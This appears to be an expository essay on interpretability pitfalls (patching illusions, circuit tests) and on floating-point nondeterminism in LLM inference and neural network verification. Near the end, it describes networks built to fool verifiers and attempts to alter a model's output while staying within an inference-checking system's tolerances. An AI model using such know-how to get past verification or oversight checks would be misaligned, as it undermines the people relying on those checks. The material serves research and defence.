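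This reply is convincing, and the failure on new names supports it, since a mapping that had found something the network uses should also work on names it wasn't trained on. But the reply gives the analyst no rule for choosing the restriction. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They also note that even a rotation sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can learn part of the task too.

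### Patches that open a dormant route

Even when a patch uses a single direction instead of a flexible mapping, it can succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units. The input x goes to units 1 and 3, and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 does not affect the output and unit 2 is always 0, so the network copies x through unit 3.

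Suppose an experimenter patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching unit 3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. If the experimenter instead patches only the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, their average is 2.5 in the first run and 0.5 in the second, so the patch raises both units by 2. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch looks just as successful, but it worked by taking a difference from a unit that doesn't affect the output and adding it to a unit that is never active in normal runs.

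Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that carries the order of the two names, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Replacing all the layer's activations raised the preference by 8 per cent. Patching only the direction they found reduced it by 46.7 per cent. After they removed the component of this direction that the rest of the model cannot read, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. An analyst who relied on the 46.7 per cent figure would add an edge to the circuit for a route that the unpatched model does not rely on.

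Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how networks represent information. They applied the removal test to unit 3 of the toy network, the route that everyone agrees is genuine. Its readable component is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine route would count as an illusion under this test.

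The result depends on whether the readable component is rescaled to length 1, as in the original code. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length and write that rescaling would make the result worse, but rescaling restores the full output of 5. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction, because this network has only one output and so only one readable direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction, at 2.6, does better than the genuine one. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and the test may still work in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

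Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often has several contributors, so a contributor that consistently shifts half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. They also acknowledge that the layer could be described as containing two real signals that normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because, by the same reasoning, almost every MLP between two communicating parts would contain such a pair.

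Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show how to measure the excess. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching the perpendicular parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. If the effects added up exactly in Makelov and colleagues' results, patching the rest of the MLP layer would have an opposite effect of about 55 points.

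Training can favour such parts. The usual objective for distributed alignment search keeps rewarding larger effects, and in one small model the learned direction moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They also found that learned directions had effects at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence of a route unless patching the whole state there also has an effect.

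### Statistical tests and transfer

Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria like Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it is minimal. Of the six published circuits they tested, one passed the minimality test, while two others could lose 20 per cent of their edges with little effect. The tests replace judgement about what counts as a small difference with a stated standard, but their interventions still act only on the graph's own edges.

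*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show responses to photographs of people. The paper recommends comparing each explanation with one that the same method finds in a network with random weights. This control would have exposed the perfect alignments that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained models. It wouldn't expose an omitted channel, because the paper's framework assumes that the network's computation graph is its true causal graph.

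Another approach is to find a circuit under one condition and test it under another. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a sequence such as A B C D appears, A B C appears again later, and the model has to produce D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger but did not appear to use a separate mechanism. Edges found in only one band also helped in the others, and in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that use different parts, and their method detected the difference.

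The researchers also measured how much a circuit can gain from connections that are not in it. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any part that belongs to the circuit, including edges that are not on the analyst's list. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed edges. The extra edges were all on the computation graph, so the researchers could switch them off and measure their effect. Nobody can do that for an omitted channel until someone has identified it, and its contribution to a circuit's score could be just as large.

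Testing a circuit in a new condition can expose an omitted channel only if the channel behaves differently there. Rare and common tokens run through the same arithmetic on the same machine, so success on both doesn't show whether the model relies on rounding. The test also means little if the circuit works badly in the original condition. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of only 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three.

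### What an unexplained remainder could be

When a circuit recovers 87 per cent of a model's performance, the missing 13 per cent can have causes other than an omitted channel. The circuit may lack a part or feature that is on the graph, such as another backup head. The description may include the right parts but approximate them badly, for instance by treating a continuous quantity as a yes-or-no variable. Ablation itself can also reduce performance by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce.

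Redwood Research could not tell which of these causes explained the shortfall in its bracket checker. It suggested missing pathways or imperfectly identified features. For the induction heads, adding pathways closed most of the gap, so most of the original error came from edges that were in the graph but not in the hypothesis. Any of these causes could still explain the last 14 points. Similarly, in the worm, better estimates of the strengths of known connections accounted for most of the mismatch between the wiring diagram and the measured signals.

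The example with A and B has the same ambiguity. An analyst who measures 3 where the diagram gives 2 can repair the diagram by adding a route from A to B or by making B double its input. Both repairs fit the normal output, so the analyst has to change A to tell them apart. If the extra signal came from outside the graph, such as from the supply voltage or the other examples in a batch, changing A or B would not identify its source. The analyst would have to change the supply voltage or the batch and see whether the discrepancy changed too.

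## Testing by changing the arithmetic, the batch or the machine

An experimenter who can't intervene on a missing channel can still change the conditions in which it operates. A graph that assumes exact arithmetic predicts the same output whatever the number format, the order of addition, the other requests in the batch or the chip. If changing one of these changes the output, the graph is missing something. Thompson did this kind of test when he ran his evolved circuit at other temperatures and in another region of the chip. Language models routinely fail such tests, usually because of rounding, so it is harder to determine whether a failure matters than to find one.

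### A sum that depends on its order

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Between 1 and 2, this format can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.0078). If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 because it is slightly closer to that than to 1. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

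Exact numbers have the same sum in any order, so the two different results show that the program does something an exact description leaves out. Changing to a number format that rounds less removes the discrepancy, which points to rounding as the cause.

Matching results are weaker evidence than differing ones. A computer gets 7 when it adds 1, 2 and 4 in any order, even though it follows the same rounding rules that make some other sums depend on order. The test must also vary a condition that affects the channel. Changing the batch, for example, would probably have made no difference to Foerster's linear network.

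### Why an answer depends on how busy the server is

At temperature 0, a language model always picks the most probable next token, yet the same prompt often produces different text. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of addition. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued that this is not the main cause. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits every time, and the cores' finishing order almost never affects a sum in the operations a language model needs to produce text.

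A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the result. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide one sum among several cores and then combine the parts, which changes the order in which the numbers are added. Users can't see how many other requests the server is handling, so to them the result varies unpredictably.

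The lab demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The row's results should have been identical but differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect, because each result is a sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, and most of them cancel.

The lab also tested the effect on text by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, because the new kernels do the same mathematics and mainly fix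 the order of addition.

### Changing the number format and the GPU

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect benchmark scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature 0 in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation across configurations, in percentage points, of accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

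| Model | bfloat16 | Half precision | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With 30 problems, one answer changes the score by 3.3 points, so even the largest figure corresponds to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The text of its answers changed much more than the scores. More than 90 per cent of its answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point in bfloat16, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. On AIME'24, the standard deviation of its answer length for a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens.

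The first two models in the table are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. A longer text has more places to diverge, and every token after the first difference depends on it. In one case, "know" was more likely than "have" under one configuration, at 49.75 per cent to 43.91 per cent, but "have" was more likely under another, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using three models and four benchmarks in bfloat16, again at temperature 0. Depending on the model and benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems. On a single GPU, up to 25 per cent of answers differed between runs because the make-up of the batches varied.

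Cooper and colleagues also found that a test meant to vary only the machine can accidentally vary the input, so it is informative only if the experimenter has checked that the inputs are identical. The standard prompt template for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, inserts the current date. When a set of runs continued past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6 per cent of problems diverged in what looked like a hardware effect. Cooper and colleagues fixed the date in all the results they report.

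### When the variation is noise

These results show that the output depends on the arithmetic, but not that the models rely on it. Most of the variation looks like chance decisions between nearly equal options.

Cooper and colleagues explain it with two quantities. The margin g is the gap between the logits of the two most likely next tokens, and Δ is the amount by which a different GPU shifts that gap. The choice of token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap and in the right direction. If the margin and the shift are unrelated, the probability that a given token changes is

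p = ½ P(g < |Δ|)

and the probability that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, but about 1 per cent of tokens had a margin below 0.1. The median shift in bfloat16 was 0.063. If 0.6 per cent of margins are smaller than that, the chance of diverging at each token, p, is 0.3 per cent. A 300-token answer then has a 59 per cent chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token answer has a 95 per cent chance. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which Cooper and colleagues observed any divergence, the predicted rate was typically about 1.5 times the measured one. A calculation that treats rounding as unrelated to the model's choices gives roughly the right amount of variation, but it would not reveal a model that relied on rounding for only a few tokens.

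Greater precision makes these changes rarer but never rules them out. For values below about 0.1, the share of tokens whose margin is smaller than a given value is roughly proportional to that value, so making the shift ten times smaller makes changes about ten times rarer.

Averaging gives further evidence that the differences between configurations are noise. Yuan and colleagues also sampled tokens according to the models' probabilities and averaged the scores over several runs. For the DeepSeek-Qwen model in bfloat16, the standard deviation of these averages across six configurations on AIME'24 fell from 1.72 points with 16 runs each to 0.37 points with 64, and it fell for the other three models too. If some configurations made a model consistently better, more runs would make that difference clearer instead of shrinking it.

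Evidence that a network relies on the arithmetic used in training would be consistently higher accuracy with that arithmetic than with a more exact version, over enough problems and repetitions to exclude luck. Restoring only the suspected effect, such as a particular rounding step, would restore the accuracy. A comparison model trained without the effect would not lose accuracy from the same change, which would make it less likely that the change would damage any network. Murphy's comparison of networks with their flattened versions comes closest to this standard.

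Small numerical differences can also affect performance without doing anything useful for the model. In reinforcement learning, one program often runs the model to generate answers, and another adjusts the model's weights according to how well those answers scored. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for this mismatch, the model's score collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical bits, and also when they differed but the training method corrected for it. The lab describes one run of each kind, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the result is typical, any explanation of the failure would need to include the mismatch.

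### Dependence checks

An experimenter can also change one input and compare outputs that, according to the graph, shouldn't depend on it. In a language model, the graph has no path from one user's request to another user's output, or from a later word to an earlier prediction. This dependence check doesn't require knowing the correct output.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, kept one question fixed while changing the others in its batch, and compared the token probabilities. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing texts, because a probability can change without changing the chosen token. They tested four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei chip, and the variation was similar for all of them. It was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1.

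A small shift in a token's logit changes its softmax probability p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. A shift of 0.06 changes a probability of 0.5 by 0.015, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0006. Similar rounding errors in the logits would therefore produce the observed pattern without any special connection between the questions.

The check also works on single operations. Cooper and colleagues computed one row's result alone and in larger batches, then compared the bits. With their own kernels, which always add in an order determined by the size of the problem, the bits were identical at every batch size tested up to 64. With the manufacturer's kernels on two of the three GPUs, the bits changed at every batch size tested from 2 upwards, even in 32-bit arithmetic.

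*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes using this kind of check to decide whether to accept GPU kernels written by a language model. The paper also separates dependence on the batch from variation between identical runs. An experimenter should therefore repeat the same batch before changing it. If the output varies between those repeats, a difference in output between two batches doesn't show that the other requests in the batch caused it.

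A failed check shows that a dependence exists, but not what information it carries. Thinking Machines Lab stresses that a request's output depends on the size of the batch, and that no information leaks from one request to another. An experimenter could test this by keeping the number and length of the other requests the same and changing only their words. If the kernels' order of addition depends only on size, the output should stay identical to the last bit. A change would suggest that the content of the other requests affects the output, as it does with batch normalisation or expert-choice routing. The shuffling tests on those networks also showed that the networks had learned to use the connection.

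Exact comparison can also locate the source of a difference. Cooper and colleagues used their own kernels for the linear layers and eliminated divergence between GPUs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, one problem diverged, at one of 381,426 tokens. They compared intermediate values on the three GPUs and found that the first difference, of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, came from the first layer's attention, where they had not fixed the order of addition. This difference grew through the later layers until it changed a choice between two tokens with almost equal logits. The final answer to the problem was the same on all three GPUs.

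### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

A dependence check covers only the changes someone tries. Formal verification attempts to prove that a property, such as robustness to small changes in an image, holds for every input in a range. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, as the certifier in Murray's tests did.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that proofs of a neural network's robustness can fail. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on photographs. For each network, they chose 32 images on which a verifier had proved it robust, and darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded. Then they searched within the distance covered by the proof for an image that the running network classified differently. They did this for five implementations of the convolutional layers, all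 of which compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. An implementation using a fast algorithm with unusually large rounding errors accounted for 32 of these, and another implementation for only eight, so whether the proof held depended on which implementation ran the network. The verifier also rounded its own arithmetic, which may explain some of the failed proofs. Because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, the 82 cases don't indicate how often a proof about an ordinary image is wrong.

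More careful arithmetic in the verifier would not close this gap. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be theoretically sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the exact-number network, without being practically sound, meaning that everything it proves is true of the network as deployed.

Many verifiers use interval analysis and round the ends of each range outwards. Suppose a program adds 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. If the verifier adds the two large numbers first, they cancel, and it gets a narrow range around 0.1, the exact answer. But if the deployed program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ first, the 0.1 is lost in rounding, and the program returns 0, which is outside the verifier's range.

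Szász and colleagues proved that interval analysis can always miss a possible result in this way if the program may add the numbers in any order. The analysis is reliable if the program uses one known order and the verifier follows it with the same precision and rounding. Otherwise the verifier must find the orders that give the smallest and largest results. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find these orders, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is computationally intractable in general. They also built demonstration networks whose behaviour depended on the environment in which they ran, and each of the eight verifiers they tested failed to detect this in at least some cases.

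These networks were deliberately altered, whereas Murray found no failures at practical distances in ordinary image classifiers. The gap is therefore most serious when someone has to trust a network from an unknown source.

In exact arithmetic, the activation function softsign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Converting a network between software formats can also introduce errors. Verifiers usually analyse an exported copy of the network, and *TorchLean* (2026) warns that export can change the network's meaning. *TorchLean* proposes using the same formal representation to run the network and to prove things about it.

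### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to include rounding in the proof. A certifier of the kind Murray studied approves an image if

m > Lε

where m is the difference between the scores of the chosen class and a rival, L is the most this difference can change per unit of distance, and ε is the distance to cover. Murray's new version requires

m > Lε + E

where E is a limit on how far rounding can shift the difference anywhere within that distance. If m is 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.3, the old certifier approves the image. If E is 0.25, the new one does not.

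The new certifier leaves some robust images uncertified. On handwritten digits, the share of certified images fell from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent, but on a set of colour photographs it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent. Running the photograph network in 64-bit arithmetic beforehand, to measure its rounding errors, raised the photograph share to 32.95 per cent. In half precision, the certifier certified no images for any network. It also certified none for the digit classifier that Murray had altered to amplify rounding, so an analysis that includes rounding can distinguish that network from the original.

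Developers can also fix the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's kernels, which do this, increased the time for 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-weight model from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, a program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one such kernel for matrix multiplication was 63 per cent slower at its peak than the standard one. It proposes instead generating text with fast kernels, checking it against a repeatable calculation, and redoing any tokens that differ.

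Full 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by 34 per cent by storing weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. Cooper and colleagues' kernels do the same conversion inside the GPU, fix the order of addition, and run 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as that method. Fixing the order makes the rounding errors the same on every run but doesn't remove them, so a network's computation could depend on them and still pass every test that compares repeated runs.

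Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so a sum is the same in any order unless the total is too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method that still uses floating-point hardware. If every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.004, rounding to the nearest 0.01 recovers the correct sum.

The coarser numbers alter the network, so developers may need to train it specially. They also make verification harder in theory. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that checking the exact behaviour of such networks is PSPACE-hard. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than those in NP, the class that includes the same task for networks in exact numbers. But tools are improving. Debbas, Goubault and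 Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, calculated limits on the error that coarser numbers introduce. On standard verification benchmarks, their limits were about 70 to 85 per cent narrower than an earlier tool's for the two smallest ranges of input, and took 65 to 80 per cent less time to compute.

A different approach is to accept small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking that a company renting out computing power ran the agreed model. The system compares the results of individual operations, such as a matrix multiplication, and allows a limited error in each. The largest error that floating-point arithmetic permits is a safe but loose limit. Limits based on measurements from several GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. When Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's output while staying within the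 limits, they succeeded in up to 2.4 per cent of attempts with the theoretical limits and in none with the measured ones.

The system is designed to catch substituted models and altered results. It adds only about 0.3 per cent to the running time of an 8-billion-weight model, although someone has to repeat the calculation to detect a wrong result. It can't show that a model's graph is complete, because unaltered runs of a model that relies on rounding would also stay within the limits.
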